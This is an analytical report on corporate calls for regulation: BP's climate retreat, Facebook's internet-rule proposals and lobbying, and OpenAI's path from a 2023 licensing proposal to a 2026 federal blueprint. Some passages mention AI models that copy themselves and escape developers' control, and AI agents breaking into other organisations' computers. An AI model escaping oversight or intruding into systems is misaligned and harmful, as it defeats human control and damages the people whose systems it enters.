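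Weak climate policy made low-carbon business harder, but BP had helped to keep policy weak in at least one state. A stronger law of the kind BP favoured would probably not have saved the plan. Burning a barrel of oil releases about 0.43 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a carbon price of $40 a tonne adds roughly $17 to the cost of using it. Between August 2020 and 2022, the market price of a barrel rose by about $55. Even if BP had paid the whole carbon price itself, which no oil company expects to do, it would have earned far more per barrel than when Looney made his promise. A much higher carbon price or a direct limit on production, neither of which BP asked for, might have changed that.

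The retreat also damaged BP's standing as a forecaster. Its 2020 view of how fast the world would leave oil was badly wrong, as Auchincloss in effect conceded. But BP's advice about the design of carbon markets did not depend on that forecast, and the company continued to defend Washington's law while giving up its own targets.

### BP in 2026

Meg O'Neill, the former head of the Australian gas company Woodside, replaced Auchincloss in April 2026, becoming BP's third permanent chief executive since 2020. A few weeks later the board dismissed the chairman, Albert Manifold, over his conduct, according to Executive Digest's *BP reorganiza estrutura e reforça aposta no petróleo e gás* (2026). Mishra's *BP announces two-segment overhaul to simplify operations* (2026) reports that BP reorganised itself into two divisions, upstream and downstream, on 1 July. The old structure had included a division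 called "gas and low carbon energy".

O'Neill inherited the strategy of February 2025 and has concentrated on costs and debt. BP's profit more than doubled to $3.2 billion in the first quarter, but in July she said the company had to simplify its portfolio and tighten its capital spending (The Irish Times' *BP CEO says company must sharpen financial discipline* (2026)). She has put BP's North Sea fields and American biogas business up for sale (Morningstar's *BP's New CEO to Outline Strategy as Balance Sheet Strengthens* (2026)). BP bought the biogas business, which makes fuel from landfill gas, for about $4 billion in 2022, when it was one of the company's main investments in the energy transition.

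O’Neill is due to present her own strategy on 15 December. The Business Index's *BP’s Meg O’Neill Heads Into Her First Strategy Reveal* (2026) describes her choice as between buying back shares, producing more oil and gas, and keeping a larger financial reserve.

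## Facebook, 2019–2026: the call for internet rules and the laws that followed

In March 2019 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder and chief executive, asked governments for new internet rules. The company had just been through a year of scandals, and regulators in several countries were already investigating it.

The worst scandal concerned Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that worked on American political campaigns and had obtained Facebook users' data through a personality quiz. About 300,000 people added the quiz app, but Facebook also let it collect information about their friends. This may have exposed the data of a further 87 million people, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Facebook refuses to address serious privacy deficiencies despite public apologies* (2019). The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating whether Facebook had broken a privacy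 agreement it signed in 2012. The company told investors that spring to expect a fine of $3 billion to $5 billion, according to Advertising Law Updates' *Business Takeaways from the FTC $5 Billion Settlement with Facebook* (2019). Facebook settled in July for $5 billion, about 9 per cent of its 2018 revenue.

On 15 March a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack live on Facebook. The video had about 4,000 views before Facebook took it down, but users kept uploading copies, and the company removed 1.5 million in the first 24 hours. DW's *Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg calls for internet regulation* (2019) reported Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern's complaint that people could still find the footage four days later. Zuckerberg's op-ed appeared in the Washington Post on 30 March.

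### The four requests

In *Four Ideas to Regulate the Internet*, Zuckerberg agreed that Facebook had too much power over speech and asked for rules in four areas. He did not name a bill, an agency or the size of any penalty.

| Area | Rule he proposed | Who would enforce it | What Facebook already did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | Minimum standards for what platforms prohibit, systems to enforce them, quarterly reports | Outside bodies would set standards and measure companies against them; he did not say who would punish failure | Published reports on removals and was creating an appeals body |
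| Elections | Common standards for identifying political advertisers, covering divisive issues as well as candidates | Not stated | Checked advertisers' identities in many countries and kept a searchable archive |
| Privacy | The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as a common global framework | Authorities able to impose sanctions | Had been subject to the GDPR in Europe since May 2018 |
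| Data portability | A right to move one's data from one service to another | Not stated | Offered downloads and supported a shared transfer format |

The content rules would have cost Facebook aLower share of its revenue than they would have cost a small rival. Suppose a network with $500 million in annual revenue had to spend $20 million a year, or 4 per cent of that revenue, on reviewers, software and reports. Facebook could spend ten times as much and use less than 0.4 per cent of its 2018 revenue of $55.8 billion. It was also already spending most of this money.

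The election rules would have cost Facebook little too, since political advertising brought in well under 1 per cent of its revenue. They would also have relieved it of the unpopular job of deciding which advertisements counted as political.

The request on privacy was the most concrete and the only one that pointed to a serious penalty. The GDPR lets regulators fine a company up to 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or about $2.2 billion based on Facebook's 2018 turnover. But Facebook had already paid to comply in Europe, while many American companies had not. Zuckerberg also wanted one framework in place of rules that varied "by country and state". In the United States, that implied a federal law that would preempt state privacy laws such as California's. Quodling (2019), in *Zuckerberg's 'new rules' for the internet must move from words to actions*, thought that a single standard appealed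 to Facebook because complying with it would cost far less than complying with dozens.

Such a standard was also unlikely. Meyer (2019), in *Mark Zuckerberg Has Made the Case Against a Fragmented Internet*, pointed out that the GDPR lets people demand the removal of some outdated or irrelevant information about themselves, a right that would conflict with the US Constitution's free-speech protections. Brendan Carr, a member of the US communications regulator, rejected the content proposal on similar grounds, saying that Facebook wanted the government to police speech on its behalf.

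Data portability could have hurt Facebook the most. People stay on a social network largely because their friends are there, so a right to take photographs elsewhere does little for competition, while a right to take a list of friends might do a lot. Facebook's tool moved photographs and posts but not friend lists. The company had a legitimate reason to be cautious, because Cambridge Analytica had obtained its data through users' ability to hand over information about their friends. Zuckerberg wanted the law to specify who was responsible for protecting data once it moved. The following month, Canada's privacy regulators accused Facebook of pushing that responsibility onto apps and users.

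### Regulators ask for proof

Two days after the op-ed, Elizabeth Denham, the UK's information commissioner, asked Facebook to drop its appeal against the £500,000 fine she had imposed over Cambridge Analytica. BBC's *UK to Zuckerberg* reported that Facebook refused because it thought her reasoning threatened ordinary ways of sharing information online. Facebook also said she had found no evidence that British users' data had reached Cambridge Analytica. It paid the fine that October without admitting liability. A company can support a law and still dispute a penalty, and the fine was so small that paying it at once would have shown little about Facebook's support for regulation.

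In April 2019 Canada's federal privacy commissioner, Daniel Therrien, and his counterpart in British Columbia found that Facebook had broken Canadian privacy law. Facebook disputed the findings, rejected their recommendations and refused to submit to five years of voluntary audits. Therrien complained of a "stark contradiction" between the company's public promises and its conduct. He could not issue binding orders or fines, so Facebook could refuse without penalty. This lent some support to Zuckerberg's argument that governments should not rely on companies to restrain themselves.

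Facebook had also lobbied hard against the law that Zuckerberg now recommended. According to an internal memo from 2013, described in Computer Weekly's *Facebook asked George Osborne to influence EU data protection law*, Facebook executives used the World Economic Forum in Davos to press ministers about the draft GDPR. They encouraged George Osborne, then Britain's finance minister, to be "even more active and vocal" against it. They told the Irish prime minister, Enda Kenny, that the draft threatened jobs and growth. A year later Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, wrote to Kenny that changes to privacy or tax law might lead the company to consider investing elsewhere.

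Osborne denied lobbying the EU as a result. Facebook said its opponents in a lawsuit had cherry-picked the documents, and according to the memo, its executives did tell the responsible commissioner that they supported the law in general. Still, the timing of Facebook's change of mind fits its financial interests. Before 2018 the GDPR was an expense it might avoid, but by 2019 it had already paid for compliance, and copies of the law elsewhere would mainly create new expenses for other companies.

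### The white paper of February 2020

Facebook supplied some of the missing detail a year later. Zuckerberg (2020), in *Big Tech Needs More Regulation*, conceded that good regulation "may hurt Facebook's business in the near term". The next day the company published *Charting a Way Forward* (Bickert, 2020), a white paper by its vice-president for content policy, Monika Bickert. The paper dealt only with rules outside the United States.

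Bickert compared three approaches. Governments could require platforms to have certain systems, such as channels for reporting posts, appeals against removals and regularly published statistics. They could set targets for results, such as a limit on how often users see posts that break a platform's rules. Or they could list kinds of legal speech that platforms must remove. Facebook preferred the first approach. Bickert rejected laws that treat platforms as publishers, because a company would then have to approve each post before it appeared. She also wanted the rules to take account of a company's size, and suggested that some countries might need a new type of regulator.

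Her best argument was that targets can backfire. Facebook measured how long terrorist propaganda stayed up before removal. When its engineers built a tool that found old propaganda nobody had reported, the average rose considerably, even though the site had become safer. Suppose a company removes 1,000 posts after one hour each, and then finds and removes another 100 that have been up for two years. Its average jumps from one hour to about 66 days. A law that punished slow removal would have discouraged Facebook from looking for old propaganda.

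Douek (2020), in *Facebook's White Paper on the Future of Online Content Regulation*, called the white paper thoughtful and urged regulators to take its questions seriously. But she noted that Facebook's own reports created similar incentives. They featured ever larger numbers of removed posts, and nobody outside the company could check whether the removals were correct. Facebook could have allowed such checks without waiting for a law, but Douek argued that companies have little reason to volunteer because openness attracts criticism.

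Zuckerberg took these ideas to Brussels on 17 February. Thierry Breton, the EU's industry commissioner, called them "interesting" but "too slow, too low in term of responsibilities" (The Jakarta Post's *EU threatens tougher rules on hate speech after Facebook meeting* (2020)). He objected that Facebook had not mentioned its market dominance, and told reporters the company would have to adapt to Europe (Focus Malaysia's *EU industry chief tells Facebook to adapt to EU*). The EU was already considering a Digital Services Act, and Breton warned that its rules could be binding (DW's *EU threatens tough hate-speech rules after Facebook meeting* (2020)). In a public debate with Zuckerberg that May, he said that if they could not agree, "we will regulate, of course" (Bloomberg News' *EU Tech Chief Threatens Facebook's Zuckerberg With Regulation* (2020)).

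Other readers disagreed about how much Facebook was offering. ProMarket's *The Only Regulation That Mark Zuckerberg Likes Is No Regulation* argued that Facebook wanted unenforceable rules that would leave its immunity and market power intact. This is a little unfair, because Bickert discussed fines for companies that repeatedly missed a target, though she plainly preferred other methods. Just Security's *An Ambitious Reading of Facebook's Content Regulation White Paper* described the white paper as a way for Facebook to give up a substantial part of its power to make policy. It also acknowledged that many people no longer had enough goodwill toward the company to consider such modest proposals.

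### Advertisements and Section 230

Facebook then advertised its request to the public, calling for "updated internet regulations" on television, in podcasts and, at one grocery store, on the screen of a key-copying machine. The Markup's *What Does Facebook Mean When It Says It Supports "Internet Regulations"?* (2021) tracked the campaign using a panel of about 1,800 Facebook users. Among the 1,000 advertisements the panel saw most often between November 2020 and August 2021, only one came from Facebook, and it called for regulation. Facebook aimed it largely at people likely to engage with liberal political content.

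Facebook also targeted officials. In the first week of March 2021, the company and American Edge, an advocacy group it funded, bought about 70 per cent of the sponsorships in the Washington newsletters tracked in Tech Transparency Project's *Facebook Launches P.R. Blitz Ahead of Zuckerberg Testimony*.

The advertisements claimed that Congress had last passed comprehensive internet regulations in 1996. The Internet Governance Project called this false, because the 1996 law reformed telecommunications and much internet law had followed it. Facebook's own fact sheet listed a law against online sex trafficking that the company had supported in 2018.

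The campaign's main subject was Section 230, the 1996 provision that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. If a user defames a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the user but generally not the company. On 25 March 2021, Zuckerberg asked Congress to make this protection conditional for certain kinds of unlawful content (Zuckerberg 2021, *Testimony of Mark Zuckerberg*). To keep it, a platform would have to show that it had adequate systems for finding and removing such content, but it would not lose protection for missing a single post. A third party would define adequacy and could set lower standards for smaller platforms. Facebook's *The Internet Needs New Rules* went further and proposed exceptions for smaller companies.

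Critics thought the proposal would protect Facebook from competition. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued that most websites lack the staff and money to build such systems, and that duties that increase with size penalise growth. Courts would have to decide whether each website had acted reasonably, so cautious companies would delete lawful posts. EFF also pointed out that most of the problems Zuckerberg had described to Congress, such as misinformation and hateful posts, were legal in the United States, so his condition would not have applied to them.

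Senator Wyden, a Democrat who helped write Section 230, agreed in *Wyden Statement Mark Zuckerberg's Proposal to Roll Back Section 230* that the change would entrench Facebook. The campaign group Fight for the Future's *Disinformation and human rights experts* (2021) added that the change would harm human rights without reducing disinformation.

Litigation costs show why the critics were worried. Today a website can usually get a suit over a user's post dismissed early. Under the proposal, it might first have to prove that its systems were adequate. If that cost $500,000 per suit, ten suits a year would cost $5 million, which could close a small forum but would be negligible for Facebook. The critics gave Zuckerberg too little credit for suggesting lighter duties for small platforms. But he named no threshold, and the full duties would probably have been hardest on rivals just too large to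 qualify for the lighter ones.

He also asked for very little that Facebook did not already do. The Markup compared the company's detailed proposals with its practices and found that Facebook already published its standards, took reports from users, heard appeals and released figures on enforcement. It had often adopted these measures under public pressure. Nathalie Maréchal, who studied platforms at the think tank New America, said Facebook was "conceding on a point that they've already lost". She thought the focus on users' posts kept attention away from advertising, where the company made its money.

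Facebook did not lobby as though it badly wanted a law. Senator Mark Warner, who had introduced several bills on technology companies, told The Markup that Facebook's engagement had been limited and that the company still funded groups working to undermine regulation. Congress never adopted the proposal. At a 2026 hearing marking 30 years of Section 230, senators showed little sign of agreeing on any change (Tech Policy Press' *Transcript Senate Commerce Hearing on 30 Years of Section 230*). Facebook seems to have lost interest before then. By May 2022, its new advertisements promoted its privacy practices and no longer asked for regulation (AdImpact's *Internet Regulation Campaign Spending Analysis*).

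### Conduct on American bills

The Honest Ads Act, a federal bill that never became law, would have made platforms with at least 50 million monthly American visitors keep a public record of political advertisements. Facebook had already built such an archive, so the bill would have required little new work from it. The bill also exempted small rivals, so it would not have kept them out of the market. Zuckerberg endorsed it by name, but The Markup cites reporting by Quartz that Facebook lobbied against it in private.

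Facebook's position on privacy laws seems to have depended partly on who could enforce them. In 2018 it gave $200,000 to a campaign against a privacy measure on the California ballot, then withdrew that April, during the Cambridge Analytica scandal. In 2021 it supported Virginia's new privacy law, which only the state's attorney general can enforce. Illinois lets individuals sue companies that collect their biometric data without consent. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit under that law over software that recognised faces in users' photographs.

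Facebook's 2021 fact sheet also asked for uniform federal privacy rules and offered its settlement with the FTC as a "roadmap". The settlement required a privacy programme, regular risk assessments and personal accountability for executives. A similar law would have added little to Facebook's duties while extending them to competitors that had not broken any agreement. It might still have been a good law, because the duties were sensible and many other companies held sensitive data.

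In July 2022 a House committee approved a comprehensive privacy bill 53 to 2. The bill would have overridden many state laws but given individuals a limited right to sue. The full House never voted on it, mainly because California Democrats did not want to weaken their own state's law, so Facebook was not the main obstacle.

Facebook spent nearly $20 million on federal lobbying in 2020, when only five organisations spent more, and over $24 million in 2024. Its filings list the bills it lobbied on and the amount it spent, but they are of limited help in judging its position because they need not show which side it took.

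### Australia's news payment law

Facebook openly fought an Australian law in February 2021, a month before Zuckerberg proposed his change to Section 230. The law was meant to make Facebook and Google pay publishers for news. If a platform and a publisher could not agree on a price, an arbitrator would choose between their final offers.

Facebook responded by blocking news for all its Australian users. The block also removed the pages of health departments, emergency services and charities. Former employees later alleged that the company had deliberately made the block too broad, which Facebook denied. Facebook argued that it should not have to pay for news because publishers chose to post their articles, news made up less than 4 per cent of what people saw, and it sent publishers valuable traffic without charge. Some independent experts, including Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World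 Wide Web, also objected to making websites pay for links.

Facebook restored news within days, after the government agreed to take existing deals with publishers into account before applying the law to a platform. Parliament then passed the amended law. Zuckerberg had never asked for such a rule, so Facebook's opposition did not contradict his op-ed. But the company won the concession by withdrawing a service that people relied on. That gave other governments a reason to fear Facebook but did not make its advice more credible. In his March testimony, Zuckerberg told Congress that Facebook was ready to be a "productive partner".

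### Frances Haugen and the company's credibility

In 2021, Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave the Wall Street Journal and American financial regulators a large collection of internal documents. In October, she testified to the Senate that the company had repeatedly misled the public about its own research on children's safety and the effectiveness of its AI systems (EPIC's *Senate Committee Hears Testimony of Facebook Whistleblower* (2021)). According to one internal slide, Instagram, which Facebook owned, made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that this referred only to girls who already had such problems, and that on most other issues, struggling girls were more likely to find Instagram helpful.

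The documents about hate speech cast doubt on the figures Facebook gave to legislators. Bickert had written in her white paper that Facebook's software found the vast majority of the hate speech it removed before anyone reported it. The leaked documents included estimates that the software removed posts accounting for only 3 to 5 per cent of hate speech views.

Both statements can be true. Suppose users post 1,000 hateful messages that each get the same number of views, and Facebook removes 50 of them, 48 of which its software found first. The software found 96 per cent of the messages Facebook removed, but less than 5 per cent of all the hateful messages. Facebook answered that the best measure was how often people saw hate speech, and that they saw it rarely and less often than before. That is a reasonable defence, but a legislator who had heard only the first figure would have badly misjudged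 how well the software worked. Bickert herself had warned that companies might choose flattering measures.

The disclosures also damaged the Oversight Board, the appeals body that Zuckerberg had promised in his op-ed and that Facebook had set up to review its decisions about posts. In October 2021 the board complained that the company had not been fully forthcoming about a programme that gave prominent users special treatment. Facebook had told the board that the programme affected only a small number of decisions, although it covered millions of users.

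Haugen attacked Facebook's request for regulation. According to *Whistleblower to Senate*, she told legislators that the company wanted to "trick" them into thinking that privacy rules or changes to Section 230 would be enough. *Statement of Frances Haugen* argued that nobody could judge Facebook's choices while only Facebook could "look under the hood". She wanted outside researchers to have full access to its data first, so that governments could use what they learned to write sensible rules. In December 2021, she told a House committee in *Written Testimony of Frances Haugen* that Facebook had sacrificed "our safety and security" for profit.

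The company's spokesman, Andy Stone, pointed out that she had not worked on child safety or Instagram. This limited her as an expert witness, but her case rested mostly on documents that other employees had written. Her positions were more moderate than her language suggested. Platformer's *The Facebook whistleblower testifies* noted that she supported Section 230 and opposed breaking up the company.

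Legislators had long distrusted Facebook's motives, as Wyden's reaction in March shows, and Haugen gave them good reason to distrust its evidence too. DuPont kept some authority in chemistry even while governments discounted its timetables, because independent scientists could check its work, but outsiders had no comparable way to check Facebook's account of its own platform. The company, which renamed itself Meta three weeks later, still responded to Haugen's testimony by repeating that Congress should update the rules for the internet.

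### What Europe enacted

The EU adopted the Digital Services Act in October 2022. The law broadly keeps platforms' protection from liability for posts they do not know about. It requires them to provide ways to report illegal content, explain removals, hear complaints and publish figures. Platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU must also assess the risks they create, pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. The European Commission can fine them up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover.

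This is fairly close to the approach Bickert had recommended, though with stronger penalties and more outside access. The similarity is weak evidence that the EU deferred to Facebook. Breton had publicly dismissed her paper, the limit on liability came from a European law of 2000, and officials and campaigners had been working on similar ideas for years.

Meta has complied with much of the law but disputed how the Commission applies it. It successfully challenged the method for calculating the fee that large platforms pay for their supervision, arguing that companies with big audiences but no profits paid nothing. In October 2025 the Commission reached preliminary findings that Facebook and Instagram made it too difficult to report illegal posts and challenge content decisions, and that Meta's procedures made it hard for researchers to obtain public data.

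Meta denied breaking the law and said it had improved these tools. Its resistance was not entirely new, since Bickert had warned in 2020 that detailed instructions about the design of reporting tools could make them work less well. But she had also suggested that a law impose these same duties, user-friendly reporting and appeals.

The Digital Markets Act, which the EU adopted in September 2022, covered the subject Breton had found missing from the white paper. It applies only to a few very large companies, so it cannot raise small rivals' costs as critics feared Facebook's proposals would. It requires these companies to let users move their data, as Zuckerberg had asked in 2019, and restricts them from combining personal data from different services without consent. It also requires WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, to work with rival services that request it.

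Meta responded in late 2023 by asking European users to choose between accepting personalised advertising and paying for a subscription. The Commission decided this was not a free choice and fined Meta €200 million in April 2025. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, compared the decision to a tariff on an American company. Meta thought it was entitled to charge people who did not want the advertising that funded the service.

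In May 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion under the GDPR for sending Europeans' data to the United States. Meta appealed, saying that thousands of other companies relied on the same legal arrangement. The fine weakens the idea that Zuckerberg had recommended a law that could not hurt his company, though he probably did not expect a penalty that large. By 2025 Meta was spending about €10 million a year on lobbying EU institutions, more than any other technology company.

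### Meta's position since 2025

On 7 January 2025, two weeks before Donald Trump returned to the presidency, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would stop using independent fact-checkers in the United States. Users would instead write and rate notes on misleading posts. He said the fact-checkers had been politically biased and that Meta's systems had removed too much legitimate speech. Kaplan estimated that one or two in every ten removals might have been mistakes. Four years earlier, Zuckerberg had told Congress that the fact-checking programme was "industry-leading" and that a false rating cut a post's future views by more than 80 per cent.

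No American law required fact-checking, so Meta was free to stop. Zuckerberg had argued in 2019 that people should not have to rely on individual companies to deal with such problems, but he now described European rules as censorship and said he would work with Trump to resist foreign governments pressuring American companies.

Meta still supported some regulation. It backed laws, including one that Utah passed in 2025, that require app stores to check users' ages and get parents' consent before children download apps. It argued that parents should not have to repeat the process for every app. Such laws would put the main burden on Apple and Google, which run the largest app stores, and leave Meta with less checking to do.

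Meta has mostly opposed new duties for AI developers. In 2024 it objected to a California safety bill because the bill could hold developers responsible for what others did with their openly released models. Meta was then the best-known American company releasing powerful models for anyone to download and modify, so it had more to lose from such a rule than companies that kept their models private.

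In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the binding AI Act. Kaplan said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Many European companies had asked for the Act to be delayed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta still had to comply with the Act, but it had to find another way to show that it did.

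Meta also began to spend heavily on state elections. In August 2025 it created a political committee to support Californian candidates who favoured light regulation of AI, and put in $20 million. In September it added a national committee for races in other states. By early 2026 it planned to spend about $65 million on state campaigns. The company argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow American AI companies and help China. Zuckerberg had made a similar complaint about inconsistent rules in 2019, but then he was asking for legislation to replace them with common ones.

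OpenAI and Anthropic backed a July 2026 petition in which 1,224 AI workers called for regulation to "pace the frontier" of AI development. Zuckerberg disagreed in the Wall Street Journal. He argued that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, should not be "restricted to a few institutions", and was surprised that so much of the debate was "filled with doom", Semafor reported.

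The argument about concentrated power deserves an answer whoever makes it. A rule that let only a handful of approved companies build the best models would give them enormous power, and that could be hard to reverse. But slowing development would not necessarily concentrate power, and might help companies that were behind catch up. Meta itself has not always been willing to share its models widely. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it released openly, because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns.

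## OpenAI, 2023–2026: from a licensing proposal to certification of frontier models

Sam Altman asked the US Senate to regulate his industry on 16 May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The company had begun in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory worried about the dangers of advanced AI, but by then it was a fast-growing business that had received billions of dollars from Microsoft. Over the next two years OpenAI opposed or tried to soften specific laws and asked the White House for relief from state rules. In 2026 it proposed federal oversight again, in much more detail.

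### The Senate testimony of May 2023

Altman proposed an agency, American or global, that would license the most powerful AI systems and could withdraw the licence of a company that broke safety standards. He also wanted the agency to block models that could copy themselves and escape their developers' control, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023). Independent experts would audit the companies. He cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, as a precedent for an international regulator.

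Altman's proposal was more specific than Zuckerberg's request in 2019. He wanted licences for a particular class of companies, and the penalty was serious because a developer without a licence could not sell its main product. But he named no bill and did not say which systems would count as powerful. He also took little immediate risk, because Congress showed no sign of writing sweeping AI rules. Licensing might even have protected OpenAI by burdening newcomers more. O'Brien (2023), in *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems*, reported the same day that Altman and other executives welcomed some oversight but warned against heavy-handed rules.

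The senators were unusually friendly. Altman had dined with about 60 members of Congress the night before, and several told reporters he had impressed them. Quartz's *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI* cites a Washington Post reporter who found the hearing "much less combative" than the first appearances of Zuckerberg and the heads of Google, Amazon and Twitter. When Senator John Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to run the new agency, Altman said he loved his current job and offered to send recommendations.

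One senator deferred to Altman enough to ask him to help choose OpenAI's regulator. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, said Congress had failed to act in time on social media and now had a duty to do better. He and his colleagues wanted advice about problems that had not yet happened, and few people outside the AI companies could offer it. Altman gained the senators' respect, but Congress never created the agency he had proposed.

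Commentators immediately compared him with earlier technology executives. Quartz pointed out that many of them had also asked for rules, and called doing so a "smart maneuver" for a company that expects regulation and would like to help shape it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had helped write the Biden administration's plan for an AI bill of rights, thought that fear of super-powerful systems was unfounded and distracted people from existing harms such as discrimination. He was right that those harms needed attention, but the fear looks much less far-fetched now that AI agents have broken into other organisations' computers.

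### Europe's AI Act and California's SB 1047

A month after the hearing, *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) used European Commission documents to show that OpenAI had tried to weaken the EU's AI Act. In 2022 the company had repeatedly told officials that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, should not count as "high risk". That label would have imposed strict requirements for transparency, traceability and human oversight (extract in Slashdot, *OpenAI Lobbied the EU To Water Down AI Regulation*, 2023).

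OpenAI's reason was that a general-purpose system is not high-risk in itself, although some uses of it may be. On this view, a tool for screening job applicants might need strict rules, but the model it runs on would not. The argument was reasonable, and IBM's representative made a similar one at the Senate hearing. Accepting it would also have moved much of the legal burden from OpenAI to its customers.

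The lobbying did not flatly contradict Altman's testimony, since GPT-3 was far weaker than the systems he wanted to license. It also came before the testimony, so it is not evidence that OpenAI later abandoned the position he took there. But Altman did not sound eager for binding rules in Europe. In late May 2023 he said that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the Act, and he withdrew the remark within days.

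Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, was a clearer test. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, maintain the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued them. The bill was milder than Altman's proposal in that it required no licence.

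OpenAI opposed California's AI safety bill in a letter to Wiener dated 21 August 2024, saying it supported federal regulation that would address the risks and keep the United States ahead in AI (OpenAI, 2024). According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that only federal rules could protect the country's lead over rivals such as China.

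The argument about engineers leaving was weak, because SB 1047 applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever its staff lived. Kwon had a better case for federal rules, since the federal government has classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks that no state can match. OpenAI had also endorsed a Senate bill to make the government's AI Safety Institute permanent, but that bill relied on voluntary standards. SB 1047 nearly became law, while no federal bill with similar duties was close to passing.

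Two former OpenAI researchers criticised this position in their own letter, according to DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. His main objection was that it singled out the most expensive models regardless of how people used them, so OpenAI's letter may not have been decisive in the veto.

### Relief from state laws, and political money

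In March 2025 OpenAI responded to the new Trump administration's request for ideas on AI policy by proposing a voluntary partnership. Companies would give the government access to their models and expertise, and in return would get relief from state AI bills, of which OpenAI counted 781 that year. OpenAI again cited competition with China, where DeepSeek had just released a strong and cheap model. The proposal was a change from 2023, when Altman had wanted companies to need the government's permission.

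Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 for a hearing about competition with China. He asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", and said it would be disastrous to require companies to get government approval before releasing a model. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, found that he hardly mentioned AI safety, which he had raised dozens of times in 2023. By then, OpenAI was promoting Stargate, a $500 billion data centre project, and nearly a fifth of its staff worked in sales.

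The subject of the hearing explains some of the change in emphasis, but not why Altman rejected prior approval, the core of his 2023 proposal. He mostly cited the race with China, which was already under way in 2023, instead of saying that he now thought licensing unworkable and why.

OpenAI's leaders also made personal political donations. Altman gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. Greg Brockman, the company's president, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., the main political committee supporting Trump. They also became major donors to Leading the Future, a political committee that campaigns against what it regards as a harmful patchwork of state AI laws. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Brockman said the couple gave to support policies that advance American innovation.

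One of Leading the Future's first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of the most capable models. In June 2026 OpenAI recommended the act as a foundation for federal legislation. The donations from OpenAI's president were personal, so they do not prove what the company wanted. But a legislator who heard OpenAI praise the RAISE Act could reasonably wonder why the company's president had helped pay for a campaign against Bores.

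### The June 2026 blueprint

By the middle of 2026 OpenAI could no longer expect to avoid state rules. In July 2025 the US Senate had voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year freeze on state AI laws. California passed a safety law, SB 53, that September, and New York followed with the RAISE Act. Legislators in Illinois advanced a bill that would also require independent audits.

On 2 June 2026 OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a plan for a national law. The company recommended that Congress copy the common parts of the three state measures, a method it called "reverse federalism". Developers of the most capable models would publish safety plans, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and hire an independent auditor every year. They would remain liable for severe harms. Congress would then override state laws that dealt with the same risks.

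OpenAI also wanted to strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests AI models. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, developers would have to submit the most capable models for evaluation before releasing them publicly. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and the developer would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

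The same week, President Trump signed an executive order that made review voluntary and put the National Security Agency in charge of it. OpenAI preferred a civilian scientific agency (SiliconANGLE, *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety*, 2026). The company therefore asked for more than the administration wanted, which it had not done in 2025.

Khan (2026) reviewed the plan line by line in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Khan found that OpenAI had specified the preemption of state laws far more fully than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors on which the rest of the plan depended. No agreed method existed for measuring loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. OpenAI did not define "severe risk", although the evaluation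 and whistleblowing duties relied on the term. Very few qualified auditors existed. Congress can cancel state laws in a single vote, but the methods, thresholds and supply of assessors would take years to develop. In the meantime, developers might face neither state rules nor a working federal system.

OpenAI could reply that it wanted preemption only with "this comprehensive federal framework in place". That could mean once Congress passes the law or once CAISI is ready to enforce it. If it means the first, Khan's worry is justified, because OpenAI wanted the compulsory evaluations to wait until CAISI had the capacity.

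The deadline is a more serious weakness. Suppose CAISI can finish 12 evaluations a year, and five developers each release four models a year that need evaluation. At least eight of the 20 models could then legally reach the public without a finished evaluation. Khan suggested giving CAISI a limited extension instead. But OpenAI had a fair reason to want some time limit, because an agency that can delay a product indefinitely can in effect block it, even if the law does not grant that power.

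Khan also doubted that the country needed a new industry of private assessors for about five companies when the government could do the work itself. The choice matters because each developer would hire and pay its own private assessor. OpenAI also wanted CAISI to develop its tests with the companies, which would give them a say in what counts as dangerous. Some company influence is unavoidable while most of the expertise is inside the companies, but Khan argued that the public body should make the final decisions.

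### Altman's forum and the three companies' plans

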